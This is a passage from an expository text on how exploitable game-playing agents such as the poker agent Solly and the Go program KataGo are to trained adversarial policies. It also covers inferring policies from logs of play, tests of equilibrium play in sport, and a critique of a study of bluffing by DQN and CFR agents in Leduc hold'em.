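The attackers won about 1.0 unit per round against a copy of Solly from early in training, and about 0.25 against later copies. Winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round. If Solly's policies formed an equilibrium, no attacker could average more than zero over the three seats, so even the later copies were exploitable.

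The score may have fallen from 1.0 to 0.25 because Solly became less exploitable, or because its remaining weaknesses became too hard for a DQN agent to find in a million steps. Dewey and colleagues tried an attacker with layers four times as large, and it did no better, so network size was probably not the limit. Longer training, or an attacker that searches, might still win more. They call the score a lower bound. It also covers only one attacker facing two copies of Solly, and Solly might lose more against two hostile opponents.

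In the two-player version, the attacker won 0.12 units per hand over 1,000 hands. Former Wall Street traders with decades of experience roughly broke even against Solly over 100 hands, but the standard error was 0.10 units per hand, so that match was too short to reveal a weakness of this size.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

The most striking learned attacks are on KataGo, a freely available Go program that learned mainly by playing itself. In Go, players take turns placing stones, and a group of stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. KataGo is far stronger than people in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网.

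Wang and colleagues trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. When KataGo played without search, the first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games by getting it to pass too early, at a point where the scoring rules favoured the attacker. Wang and colleagues then blocked such passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

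A second attacker, trained against the patched version of KataGo, found a different weakness. This attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where it is much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97 per cent of games to this attacker. At 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

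The attacker is nevertheless a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the attacker, which beats KataGo. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle. A Go expert on the research team learned the attacker's method from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

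### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it recovered after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. One was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

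| Program attacked | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New, with a different trick | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained, with larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
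| KataGo after nine rounds | New | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

One attack in the table gets KataGo to give away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The others all use rings. The ring attacks look much alike to a human player and are about equally easy to answer, but KataGo's training against one kind of ring did not carry over well to the next.

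The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker beat the nine-round version 81 per cent of the time at 512 visits but only 4 per cent of the time at 4,096. Against the December 2023 network, the retrained attacker's win rate fell from 65 per cent at 4,096 visits to 27 per cent at 65,536, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But attacking still took fairly little computing, as the new attacker used less than 5 per cent of the amount that had gone into the program it beat.

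KataGo's network examined the board mainly through small local patterns, which its developer had suggested might stop it from judging large rings correctly. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, yet it had the same weakness, which counts against this explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since an agent that trains only against a copy of itself faces an opponent with the same weakness and may never learn to exploit it.

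In the summer of 2026, KataGo's developers released transformer-based networks, according to the Go analysis service AI Sensei. These networks are stronger in ordinary play, but the results from 2024 give no reason to assume that changing the network alone removes the weakness. Only new attacks on these networks could show whether it does.

### How hard did the attacker look?

An attacker's win proves that the agent has a weakness and gives a lower bound on its size. Failure is much weaker evidence that the agent is sound, because the attacker may have been too weak, trained too briefly or limited to the wrong actions. Wang and colleagues found weaknesses in KataGo that, as far as they know, nobody had exploited before, even though the program had been widely used since 2019, including by professionals.

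Two agents with equal lower bounds on exploitability may still differ greatly in their actual exploitability. Suppose attackers win 200 mbb/g from each of two poker programs. One might be exploitable for 210 mbb/g and the other for 4,000, if the second program's worst mistakes come up only after bets that the attackers never tried.

In the nine-round experiment, for example, the fifth, sixth and eighth versions of KataGo held out fairly well against the attackers trained to beat them, so they seemed more robust than the final version. But the final attacker beat all three, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these versions were no more robust than the last one, and that the attackers trained against them had got stuck during training.

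To compare two agents fairly, researchers need to train the attackers against each one with the same method, computing budget, access to the policy and choice of actions, and repeat the training from several starting points. They then need to test every attacker against both agents, since an attacker trained against one can also play the other, and use the highest result any attacker achieves against each agent.

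Reusing attackers is not enough by itself, however. Without further training, the attacker that beat KataGo won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. Human players using the same idea then beat both programs.

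## What a log of play reveals about a policy

Training an attacker requires a copy of the agent to play against, but researchers often have only a behavioural log, which records the situations the agent faced and the actions it took. They may want to use such logs to infer an agent's policy or to decide whether two agents with equal results play alike.

### Counting actions

A poker log typically gives the seats, the public cards, every bet in order and the chips won for each hand. Some logs also include both players' private cards. With the cards, researchers can estimate a policy by counting:

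estimated frequency = times the agent took the action / times it reached the information set

The standard error of this estimate is

√(p(1 − p) / m)

where p is the true frequency and m is the number of times the agent reached the information set. On average, m is the number of hands multiplied by the reach probability, so it can be tiny even in a long log.

A situation that comes up once in 10,000 hands will appear about ten times in a log of 100,000 hands. If the agent bet in three of those ten, its estimated betting frequency is 30 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 65 per cent. Narrowing the margin of error to ±5 percentage points would take about 320 observations, or 3.2 million hands. Even an action that never appears in the log may be common, since an agent that bets a quarter of the time has a 6 per cent chance of not betting in any of ten visits.

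If researchers know that an agent is deterministic, like a DQN agent that has stopped exploring, one visit to each information set is enough to reveal its policy. But they can't easily tell from the log whether an agent is deterministic. An agent that bets 90 per cent of the time at an information set still has about a one-in-three chance of betting on ten visits in a row.

Counting is also accurate only if the policy stayed the same throughout the log. If an agent always bet in the first half and never bet in the second, the count gives a betting rate of 50 per cent, which was not its policy at any time.

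### What a log can miss

A log contains no evidence about situations that never arose, and the policy may have a serious weakness in one of them. For example, KataGo has a weakness against large rings of stones, but no number of games without such a ring can reveal it.

The opponent partly determines which situations appear in a log. In Kuhn poker, one equilibrium policy for the first player never opens with a bet, so the second player never has to respond to one. A second player who would fold every hand to a bet, even a king, can therefore leave the same log as one who follows the equilibrium policy. But an opponent who bet every hand would win a chip from the folding player each time.

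The opponent also affects how aggressive a policy looks. The second player's equilibrium policy bets on 44 per cent of hands against an opponent who always checks, but never bets against an opponent who always bets, because Kuhn poker doesn't allow raises.

Hidden cards cause a different problem. Many logs show private cards only at a showdown, when nobody has folded and the players compare hands. Suppose researchers use these hands to estimate how often the second player calls a bet with a queen. The equilibrium rate is one in three, but their estimate would be 100 per cent because the log doesn't show the queens that the player folded.

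Estimates of bluffing are distorted in the same way. When the first player follows the equilibrium policy with α = 1/3, a quarter of the opening bets are bluffs with a jack. An equilibrium opponent calls two thirds of the bets made with a jack but only a sixth of those made with a king, because the opponent can hold the king only when the bettor does not. As a result, bluffs make up 57 per cent of the opening bets that reach a showdown.

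The known odds of the deal can sometimes correct this bias. If the first player bets in each of 9,000 hands, the second player should receive about 3,000 queens. If the log contains 1,000 called queens, the second player called with about one third of them.

Finally, overall rates combine different hands. The three policies below open with a bet equally often, but only the middle one fits an equilibrium.

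| First player's policy | Bets with a jack | Bets with a queen | Bets with a king | Overall betting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets only kings | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Equilibrium with α = 1/4 | 25% | 0% | 75% | 33% |
| Bets only jacks | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% |

Averaging across seats can hide differences too. An agent that bets 60 per cent of hands in one seat and 20 per cent in the other has the same average as one that bets 40 per cent in both. A count of bluffs can hide similar differences, and it also depends on how the researcher defines a bluff.

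### Comparing policies directly

A better comparison uses both agents' action probabilities in the same information set. One common measure, the *L1 distance*, adds up the absolute differences in the probability of each action. If one agent bets 51 per cent of the time and checks 49 per cent, and another does the reverse, the distance is 0.04. Some researchers divide the total by the number of actions.

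Another measure compares only the agents' most likely actions. Those two agents differ by this measure, but the first matches an agent that always bets, even though its L1 distance from that agent is 0.98.

In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) used both measures on language models. They gave the models decisions from no-limit hold'em, asked for a probability for each action, and compared the answers with a commercial solver's. Giving the models short rules extracted from the solver's output cut the average distance from 0.211 to 0.100 across eight model configurations, and raised agreement on the most likely action from 57.2 to 76.1 per cent.

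Researchers can query an agent for its action probabilities even in situations that no opponent has brought about. If the program stores those probabilities or can compute them, the results have no sampling error. A language model's stated probabilities may not match how often it would take each action, so researchers may also need to give it the same decision many times and count its choices.

If researchers can only watch the agents play, they can have both play the same opponents, ideally with the same cards. This prevents differences between opponents from being mistaken for differences between agents. The agents' own early actions will still lead them into different situations later in the hand, so researchers should compare their actions at the same information sets.

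### How weights can reverse the verdict

To get a single number for a whole policy, researchers have to combine the differences from many information sets:

distance between policies = sum of (weight of information set × difference in that information set)

Someone comparing policies might weight every information set equally, by its reach probability, or by how many chips the difference in play there costs. The choice of weighting can change which policies look similar.

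Two hypothetical players, Anna and Ben, play in the second seat of Kuhn poker, and each departs from the equilibrium policy in one way. Anna calls every bet with a queen, instead of one in three. Ben bets two thirds of his jacks after a check, instead of one third. The table shows how far each policy is from equilibrium, measured by the difference in the probability of betting or calling. The last row instead shows how many more chips per hand each player loses to a best response than an equilibrium player would.

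| Weighting | Anna | Ben | Closer to equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six information sets equally | 1/9 | 1/18 | Ben |
| Reach probability, against a first player with α = 0 | 0 | 1/9 | Anna |
| Reach probability, against a first player with α = 1/3 | 4/27 | 1/18 | Ben |
| Cost against a best response | 1/9 | 1/9 | Tie |

Anna's score is zero in the second row because a first player with α = 0 never bets, so her mistake never comes up. At α = 1/3 the first player bets often, and the comparison reverses, even though both opponents follow equilibrium policies. Neither mistake loses any chips against either opponent.

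Reach probability is the natural weight for predicting what an observer will see, as long as the researcher states which opponent it assumes. Expected loss is more useful for deciding whether a difference matters, but it also depends on the opponent.

A related approach compares policies by how an opponent should respond to them. *Online Agent Modelling in Human-Scale Problems* (Bard, 2016) presents a method for grouping agents this way. Bard developed it after finding that grouping agents by similar behaviour could put together agents that call for different responses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose one player picks rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each. Paper is the best response to this player and also to one who always picks rock, although their policies are very different. A player who picks paper 40 per cent of the time and rock and scissors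 30 per cent each has a policy much closer to the first player's, but the best response is scissors.

### Inferring a policy from hidden cards

Hands that end in a fold still provide some information. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2005) uses them to infer an opponent's policy with Bayes' rule. The method starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each policy the opponent might have. After each hand, it raises the probability of the policies that were more likely to produce the observed actions. If the opponent's cards are hidden, it adds up the chance of those actions over every hand the opponent could have held.

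Suppose a second player in Kuhn poker thinks the opponent is equally likely to bet only kings or to bet every king and every jack. The second player holds a queen, faces a bet and folds. An opponent who bets only kings would have bet with one of the two possible cards, while one who also bluffs with jacks would have bet with both, so the odds are now two to one that the opponent bluffs. If the second player had called and seen a king, the odds would have been even, because both types always bet kings. A jack would have shown that the opponent bluffs.

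Southey and colleagues tested the method in Leduc hold'em, using a broad prior that treated every information set independently. They drew 1,000 candidate policies from this prior and played matches of 200 hands. When the opponents came from the same prior, the Bayesian players won more than Vexbot, a program that relied on observed frequencies. Southey and colleagues acknowledge that this is the most favourable test for their method.

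Against an equilibrium opponent, one of the 1,000 candidates dominated the others in fewer than 20 hands. But 20 hands are far too few to determine a whole Leduc policy. The method had only found the candidate that best fitted the hands so far, which might still have been a poor match for the opponent. Southey and colleagues say a larger set of candidates would reduce this problem.

Worse, if Vexbot relied on frequencies alone, it could wrongly predict that its opponent always had a winning hand. It would then keep folding, so it would never see the cards that could correct the error.

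In Texas hold'em, a player almost never sees the same information set twice, so any useful inference has to generalize across situations. For this game, Southey and colleagues used an expert-designed prior that described an opponent's policy with ten numbers, including how often the opponent bluffed compared with the equilibrium rate. The Bayesian player did only slightly better than Vexbot, and that advantage appeared late in the match. They suggest that 200 hands may not have been enough. Their method also assumes that the opponent's policy never changes, which they call unrealistic.

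### Identifying chess players by style

Telling two players apart takes much less evidence than reconstructing either one's policy. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to identify chess players from their moves. The network learned to turn each game into a list of 512 numbers, so that games by the same player get similar lists and games by different players get different ones. To identify someone, the program averages the lists from 100 of their games and finds the known player whose own 100-game average is closest.

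McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained the network on 63.7 million fast online games played by 16,181 amateurs. They compared it with a simple baseline that used only five of the player's moves from each game.

| Players to identify | Possible players | Moves used | Network's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 578 amateurs not in the training data | 2,844 | Whole games | 98% | 93% |
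| The same 578 amateurs | 2,844 | From move 15 | 86% | 24% |
| All 41,184 amateurs | 41,184 | From move 15 | 54% | 8% |
| 408 top-ranked online players | 2,157 | From move 15 | 31% | 4% |

The baseline did well on whole games because many people repeat the same memorized openings. Without the openings, the network still identified most players in the smaller pool, so their later decisions also differed in consistent ways.

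Skill alone did not explain these differences. The network was 92.6 per cent accurate at identifying players with ratings close to 1900, though restricting the ratings also left fewer people to choose from. This is strong evidence that people who get similar results can play in recognizably different ways.

Identifying a player from a log of games doesn't show how large or important the differences between players are, because even a harmless habit can identify someone if it is consistent enough. McIlroy-Young and colleagues split individual chess players' games as White by whether they opened by moving the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares. On average, a player's two sets of games were as far apart as the games of two different people.

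The experiment can't show why accuracy was lower for top-ranked players. Strong players may have more similar styles, but the network had also trained only on amateurs, and the top players' games were often faster and half of them came from another website.

### Testing for equilibrium in tennis

Economists have used logs from professional sport to test whether people play equilibrium policies. If a player mixes two actions at equilibrium, both must succeed equally often, or the player would gain by using the better one more. An opponent should also be unable to predict the player's next choice from earlier ones.

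Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), applied both tests to first serves in tennis. The server aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver tries to guess which. Walker and Wooders illustrate this with the following chances of the server winning the point, which they invented to resemble the data.

| | Receiver guesses left | Receiver guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve to the left | 58% | 79% |
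| Serve to the right | 73% | 49% |

If the receiver guesses left two thirds of the time, the server wins 65 per cent of points with either serve. At equilibrium, the server serves left about 53 per cent of the time.

Walker and Wooders studied 3,026 first serves from ten major tennis matches, divided into 40 groups by server and side of the court. Servers won 64 per cent of points when they served left and 65 per cent when they served right. The difference was significant at the 5 per cent level in only one of the 40 groups, and chance alone would produce about two. A joint test of all 40 gave a p-value of 0.852, so the data were consistent with equal success rates.

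The second test, however, showed that the players switched direction too often for their serves to be random, with a joint p-value of 0.001. People commonly make this mistake when they try to act randomly. A poker program that uses a good random number generator avoids it.

Walker and Wooders also applied the same tests to a laboratory experiment by Barry O'Neill, in which 50 people played a simple card game 105 times each. Success rates differed significantly for ten of the 50 players, compared with the 2.5 expected by chance. The joint p-value was about 10⁻¹⁴.

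Equal success rates are limited evidence of equilibrium because the server's success rates depend on the receiver's policy. In the example above, if the receiver guesses left two thirds of the time, a server who always serves left also wins 65 per cent of points. The test therefore shows whether the receiver is guessing at the right rate, but not whether the server is mixing correctly. Testing the server's mixture would require knowing how often each of the receiver's guesses succeeded, but researchers can't observe the guesses.

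The test can also miss departures from equilibrium. If receivers guessed left half the time instead of two thirds, servers would win 68.5 per cent of points on the left and 61 per cent on the right. Walker and Wooders calculated that their test would detect this departure only 58 per cent of the time.

### Penalty kicks and larger data sets

In a football penalty, researchers can see both players' choices because the goalkeeper has to dive as the kicker shoots. In *Professionals Play Minimax*, Palacios-Huerta (2003) collected 1,417 penalty kicks from professional matches between 1995 and 2000. He estimated the chance of a goal for each combination of choices, used these estimates to calculate the equilibrium, and compared it with what the players did. A kicker's "natural side" is the side he shoots to more easily.

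| Choice | Equilibrium | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots to the natural side | 61.5% | 60.0% |
| Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's natural side | 58.0% | 57.7% |

These averages combine many players, so Palacios-Huerta also tested 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers individually, each with at least 30 penalties. Success rates differed significantly between the two sides for three of the 42 players, compared with an average of 2.1 expected by chance, and a joint test gave a p-value of 0.389. Unlike the tennis players, the kickers and goalkeepers showed no significant pattern over time.

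The individual tests could detect only large differences, however. If a kicker takes 16 penalties to one side and 24 to the other, and scores about 80 per cent of them, the standard error of the difference between the two scoring rates is about 13 percentage points. The difference would have to be about 25 points to be significant. One kicker in the sample scored all 16 of his shots to one side and 75 per cent of his 24 shots to the other, a difference just large enough to be significant.

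Larger data sets give a more mixed picture. In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) examined nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 tennis matches. Men's success rates were very close to the theory's predictions, and women's were less close. Higher-ranked players came closer to equilibrium. The paper also introduced a new statistical test for data of this kind. An earlier version, *Nash at Wimbledon*, notes that Walker and Wooders's test was valid for their own data, which had many points per match and few matches.

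*Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* (2009) argues that earlier studies of real-world play often had too little data to detect departures from equilibrium. It examines far more data on pitch choices in Major League Baseball and run-or-pass choices in American football, and concludes that professionals in both sports depart from equilibrium.

### From the field to the laboratory

Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia Docet*, tested whether people who play close to equilibrium in their own sport also do so in an unfamiliar setting. They asked professional footballers to play a laboratory game with the same structure as a penalty kick. The footballers played very close to equilibrium. Their two actions earned nearly equal payoffs, and their choices followed no pattern over time. College students played much further from equilibrium.

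The economists Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley challenged this result in 2010. They tested college students, professional bridge players, world-class poker players and American professional soccer players on similar laboratory games. None of the groups generally played close to equilibrium. The economists thought this was most likely because the professionals could not transfer their skill at being unpredictable to an unfamiliar game. If so, a log of someone's play in one game may be a poor guide to how they will play another, even when the two games have the same mathematical structure.

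## Bluffing by a DQN agent and a CFR agent in Leduc hold'em

Začiragić and colleagues trained a DQN agent and a CFR agent against each other and compared how the two bluffed. To count bluffs in the logs, they first had to define a bluff. The agents won similar shares of hands, so the experiment provides direct evidence on whether players with similar results play alike.

### What counts as a bluff

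*Bayesian Poker* (Korb, Nicholson and Jitnah, 2013) defines bluffing as deliberately misrepresenting the strength of one's hand. A player can bet with a weak hand to make it look strong, which may lead an opponent with a better hand to fold, or check with a strong hand to make it look weak, which keeps the opponent in the pot. Poker players call the second kind sandbagging or slow-playing.

*The emergence of bluff in poker-like games* (Guazzini and Vilone, 2009) quotes two reasons to bluff from Von Neumann and Morgenstern. A player may bluff to make a weak hand look strong, so that the opponent folds, or to make a strong hand look weak. Opponents who know that a player bluffs call more often, including when the player has a strong hand, so a bluff can be worthwhile even when the opponent calls it. In Kuhn poker, for example, a first player who never bets a jack gives the opponent no reason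 to call with a queen, and so wins less with kings.

DQN and CFR agents have no component that represents an intention to mislead. DQN's value estimates and CFR's regrets don't represent the opponent's beliefs either. If bluffing requires intent, neither agent bluffs, even if it often raises with its worst cards.

Intent is also a poor basis for comparing programs. Korb and colleagues' program had an explicit rule to bluff in the last round with 5 per cent probability. It also chose its ordinary actions partly at random, so it sometimes raised with a weak hand without using the rule. An opponent would see no difference between the two kinds of raise.

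A functional definition classifies a bet by what it does, regardless of the player's reasons. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, call a bet a bluff if the player will lose whenever an opponent who plays optimally calls. An agent can bluff in this sense without having a concept of deception or randomising. Norman, in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy*, notes that players always bet their lowest hands in von Neumann and Morgenstern's model, though they bluff with them only some of the time in Norman's solution to a version with many bet sizes.

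Guazzini and Vilone tried to show that such bluffing can emerge from simple learning. In their four-player game, each hand was a random number between 0 and 1. The agents at first raised, called and folded with equal probability, then became more likely to repeat actions that won chips and less likely to repeat those that lost them. They learned to raise more with better hands and smaller pots. With middling hands, however, their raising rates did not fall smoothly as the pot grew, which Guazzini and Vilone took as a sign of bluffing. This is weak evidence, because noisy learning could also produce uneven rates.

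Whether a bet is a bluff under the functional definition depends on the opponent. In Kuhn poker, an equilibrium opponent never calls with a jack, so a first player who bets with a queen loses whenever the opponent calls. That bet is a bluff by Ferguson and Ferguson's definition. But if the opponent calls with every card, they hold a jack in half of the calls, and the bet is no longer clearly a bluff.

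The simplest definition of bluffing uses only the rank of the hand. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn defined bluffing as betting with the lowest card and "underbidding" as passing with the highest. Anyone can count these actions from a log that includes the cards. The definition works well for Kuhn poker because the lowest card can never win a showdown.

With more cards, the researcher has to choose a cut-off, and the right one depends on the game. *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (2019) describes a game with cards numbered from 1 to 10, in which an equilibrium player sometimes bets with a 2 and checks with a 10. The equilibrium changes substantially with how likely each player is to receive each card.

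### The experiment

Začiragić and colleagues used a full deck, which gave Leduc hold'em 13 ranks instead of three. The players posted blinds of one and two chips. Each raise added two chips before the public card and four after it, and each player could raise at most twice per round. Suits broke ties, so no game ended in a draw.

The agents trained together over 100,000 games. Before each game, the CFR agent went through the game tree ten times, using the DQN agent's current policy for the opponent's turns. The two then played the game, and the DQN agent learned from the result. After training, the agents played another 100,000 games with their learned policies, and the researchers studied bluffing in the log of these games.

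The CFR agent was always Player 1 and the DQN agent always Player 0, but this probably didn't fix who acted first. In *Bluffing tendencies in Leduc Hold’em*, a bachelor's thesis on an earlier six-card version of the experiment, Začiragić (2025) explains that the software assigned the blinds at random before each game.

### Two bluff detectors

Začiragić and colleagues counted bluffs with two detectors. The *threshold detector* gives each hand a score:

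score = 4 × rank + suit, plus 1,000 for a pair

It counts a raise as a bluff if the score is 32 or lower, which the researchers describe as any unpaired card below a ten. The formula fits that description if a two has rank 0 and the suits run from 1 to 4. A bluff counts as successful if the opponent folds immediately.

The *statistical detector* starts from a functional definition of bluffing: the hand must be weaker than an observer would expect from the action, and raising must have a higher expected value than checking or calling. The researchers approximated both conditions because the full calculation was too slow.

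For the first condition, the detector computes the average strength of the hands used to raise in a given situation. A raise meets the condition if the hand is more than half a standard deviation below that average. The detector treats pairs and unpaired hands separately. If more than 70 per cent of the raises are made with pairs, every raise with an unpaired hand meets the condition, even if the hand contains an ace.

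This measures how weak a hand is compared with the other hands the agent raises with, which may all be strong. For example, an agent might raise before the public card only with tens or better, and equally often with each card. Of the 20 cards it raises with, the four tens and three of the jacks would fall below the cut-off. The detector would therefore classify 35 per cent of its raises as misrepresentation, while the threshold detector would classify none as bluffs.

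For the second condition, the researchers used actual payoffs in place of expected values. A hand's payoff depends on what the opponent did, so a bluff that made the opponent fold may meet this condition more easily than an identical bluff that the opponent called, which would inflate the success rate. For example, if 34 of 100 bluffs succeeded and the detector discarded 13 of the failures, the apparent success rate would rise to 39 per cent. The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers obtained a payoff for checking or calling in hands where the agent had raised.

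### What the agents did

Both detectors found many bluffs by both agents, and more by CFR than by DQN. The researchers plotted the number of attempts in bar charts without stating the totals.

| | CFR | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffs attempted | More | Fewer |
| Success rate, threshold detector | 36% | 34% |
| Success rate, statistical detector | 37% | 39% |
| Ranks with most bluffs, threshold detector | 7 to 9 | 4 and 5 |
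| Ranks with most bluffs, statistical detector | 5 to 7 | 5 and 6 |
| Most common response to a bluff before the public card | Call | Call |
| Most common response to a bluff after the public card | Fold | Fold |
| Share of games won during most of training | 50–54% | 46–49% |

The DQN agent did better early in training, when it briefly won more than 55 per cent of games. The CFR agent then overtook it.

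The paper's introduction attributes the similar results to DQN bluffing less often but more successfully, but its results section describes the success rates as roughly the same. CFR's bluffs succeeded more often with one detector, and DQN's with the other.

The researchers suggest that both agents called before the public card to gather information, and became more cautious once they had it. But neither agent's objective rewards gathering information. Calling is also often cheaper before the public card. If the player with the small blind raises immediately, the opponent must pay two chips to call for a pot of six, and needs to win a quarter of the time to break even. If both players only called in the first round and one bets four chips after the public card, the other must pay four to call for a pot of eight, and needs to win a third of the time. Before the public card appears, a weak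 card also still has a chance to pair with it.

### A success rate measures the opponent

A bluff succeeds when the opponent folds to it. CFR's success rate of 36 per cent is therefore how often DQN folded to its bluffs, and DQN's rate of 34 per cent is how often CFR folded.

An opponent can't see whether a raise is a bluff, so after the same betting and public card, it should fold about as often to a raise with a nine as to a raise with an ace. The small difference arises because the opponent can't hold the bettor's card. Even an agent that raised at random would succeed about as often as a skilled bluffer if it raised in the same situations. The researchers nevertheless conclude from the similar success rates that the agents were comparably skilled.

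The success rate of a player's bluffs is therefore a poor guide to how the player bluffs. In Kuhn poker, an equilibrium opponent folds to a third of the first player's bluffs with a jack, whether that player bluffs with 3 per cent of jacks or 33 per cent.

Combining the two betting rounds can also hide differences. Suppose an opponent folds to 10 per cent of raises before the public card and 60 per cent after it. An agent that splits its bluffs evenly between the rounds will succeed 35 per cent of the time, while one that makes four fifths of its bluffs in the first round will succeed 20 per cent.

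A gap of two percentage points is not necessarily due to chance. If each agent had attempted 10,000 bluffs, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference would be about 1.3 points. The researchers give no margins of error, so readers can't tell whether the difference is statistically significant.

### How often does a bluff need to work?

A bluff doesn't have to succeed half the time to make money. Suppose a player bets b chips into a pot of p chips with a hand that cannot win if the opponent calls. The player wins p when the opponent folds and loses b when the opponent calls. If the opponent folds with probability f, the bluff breaks even when

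f × p = (1 − f) × b

which gives

f = b / (p + b)

Ferguson and Ferguson derive the same rule for a game with a two-chip pot.

Začiragić and colleagues do not make this comparison, but the break-even rates can be calculated from their bet sizes. After the public card is dealt, a player bets four chips into a pot whose size depends on the first round of betting. The last column below shows how much a bluff gains or loses on average, compared with giving up the pot, if the opponent folds 36 per cent of the time.

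| First round | Pot before the bet | Break-even folding rate | Average result at 36% folds (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No raises | 4 | 1/2 | −1.12 |
| One raise | 8 | 1/3 | +0.32 |
| Two raises | 12 | 1/4 | +1.76 |

An agent can therefore lose chips or make a good profit on its bluffs at the same success rate. Without the pot sizes, the reported rates can't show which agent bluffed better, or whether either folded at a sensible rate.

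These break-even rates are only approximate for real hands. An unpaired eight sometimes wins after a call, so a bluff with it can be called more often and still break even. But it also sometimes wins after a check, so betting has to earn more to be worthwhile. In von Neumann's model, where each player's hand is a random number between 0 and 1, the break-even rate for a pot-sized bet is one half. Ferguson and Ferguson show that the opponent instead folds five times in nine at equilibrium, because even the bettor's weak hands sometimes win after a check.

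A raise before the public card can win the pot immediately or in later betting. If the small blind calls and the big blind then raises two chips into a pot of four, the small blind must fold a third of the time for the raise to break even on immediate folds alone. The true break-even rate could be lower, since the raiser may make a pair or bluff again.

### Would a random player seem to bluff?

The threshold detector classifies raises with cards from two to nine as bluffs. These make up eight of the 13 ranks, so if an agent raised at random before the public card, the detector would count 62 per cent of its raises as bluffs. After the public card, some of those cards form pairs with it, so the figure falls to 58 per cent.

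A large number of detected bluffs is therefore not evidence that an agent learned to bluff. CFR's higher count could also mean that it raised more often with every kind of hand. The share of each agent's raises that the detector counted as bluffs would be more useful, but the researchers do not give it. Before the public card, a share well below 62 per cent would show that an agent favoured raising with strong cards, and a share well above 62 per cent would show that it favoured raising with weak ones.

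Some of the raises were not bluffs in the usual sense. Before the public card, a nine is higher than 28 of the 51 cards the opponent might hold and lower than only 20, so a player who raises with a nine probably has the better hand unless the opponent has already shown strength.

### Which hands did they bluff with?

According to the threshold detector, CFR bluffed more often as its cards got higher, up to the cut-off at nine. Začiragić and colleagues interpret this as a systematic strategy of bluffing with middling hands. However, an agent that raises more often with better cards would produce the same chart, because the detector would label all its raises with cards up to nine as bluffs. Only a chart that also covered tens through aces could distinguish this pattern from a special preference for bluffing with sevens, eights and nines.

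Theoretical models differ on which hands are best for bluffing. Ferguson and Ferguson compare two models in which the first player may bet and the opponent may then call or fold. In von Neumann's model, the first player can check instead of betting, and the players then compare hands. With a pot-sized bet, the first player should bet the best two ninths of hands and the worst ninth, and check the rest. The possible bluffing hands all lose if an optimal opponent calls, so they work about equally well as bluffs, but the better ones win more often when checked.

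In the mathematician Émile Borel's model, a first player who doesn't bet must fold. Checking then has no value, and many ways of choosing the bluffs are equally good against an optimal opponent. The player still does best to bluff with the strongest of the hands that would otherwise fold, because those hands can win if the opponent mistakenly calls with something worse.

Leduc hold'em has features of both models. After the public card, the first player can check, as in von Neumann's model. Before the public card, the player with the small blind must fold, call or raise, so raising with a hand that would otherwise fold is more like a bluff in Borel's model. CFR's raises with middling cards might therefore be sensible in one situation and a mistake in the other, and the two cases can't be told apart in a chart that combines them. Both models are only a rough guide because they leave out later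 betting and the chance of making a pair.

The evidence on DQN's preferred hands is less consistent. The researchers describe a cluster from three to six in the text, but their chart captions put the peak at four and five for one detector and at five and six for the other, with a second rise at higher ranks for the threshold detector. They conclude that DQN used weaker hands than CFR, but the two agents' most common bluffing ranks largely overlap under the statistical detector.

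### Was the CFR agent playing game theory?

According to Začiragić and colleagues, CFR bluffs more than DQN because it aims to approach an equilibrium, which requires unpredictable play, whereas DQN bluffs only when it expects to profit. But CFR doesn't reward unpredictability either. It raises with a weak hand because its running totals of regret favour raising. At a perfect equilibrium, a player bluffs only with hands for which bluffing earns at least as much as any other action.

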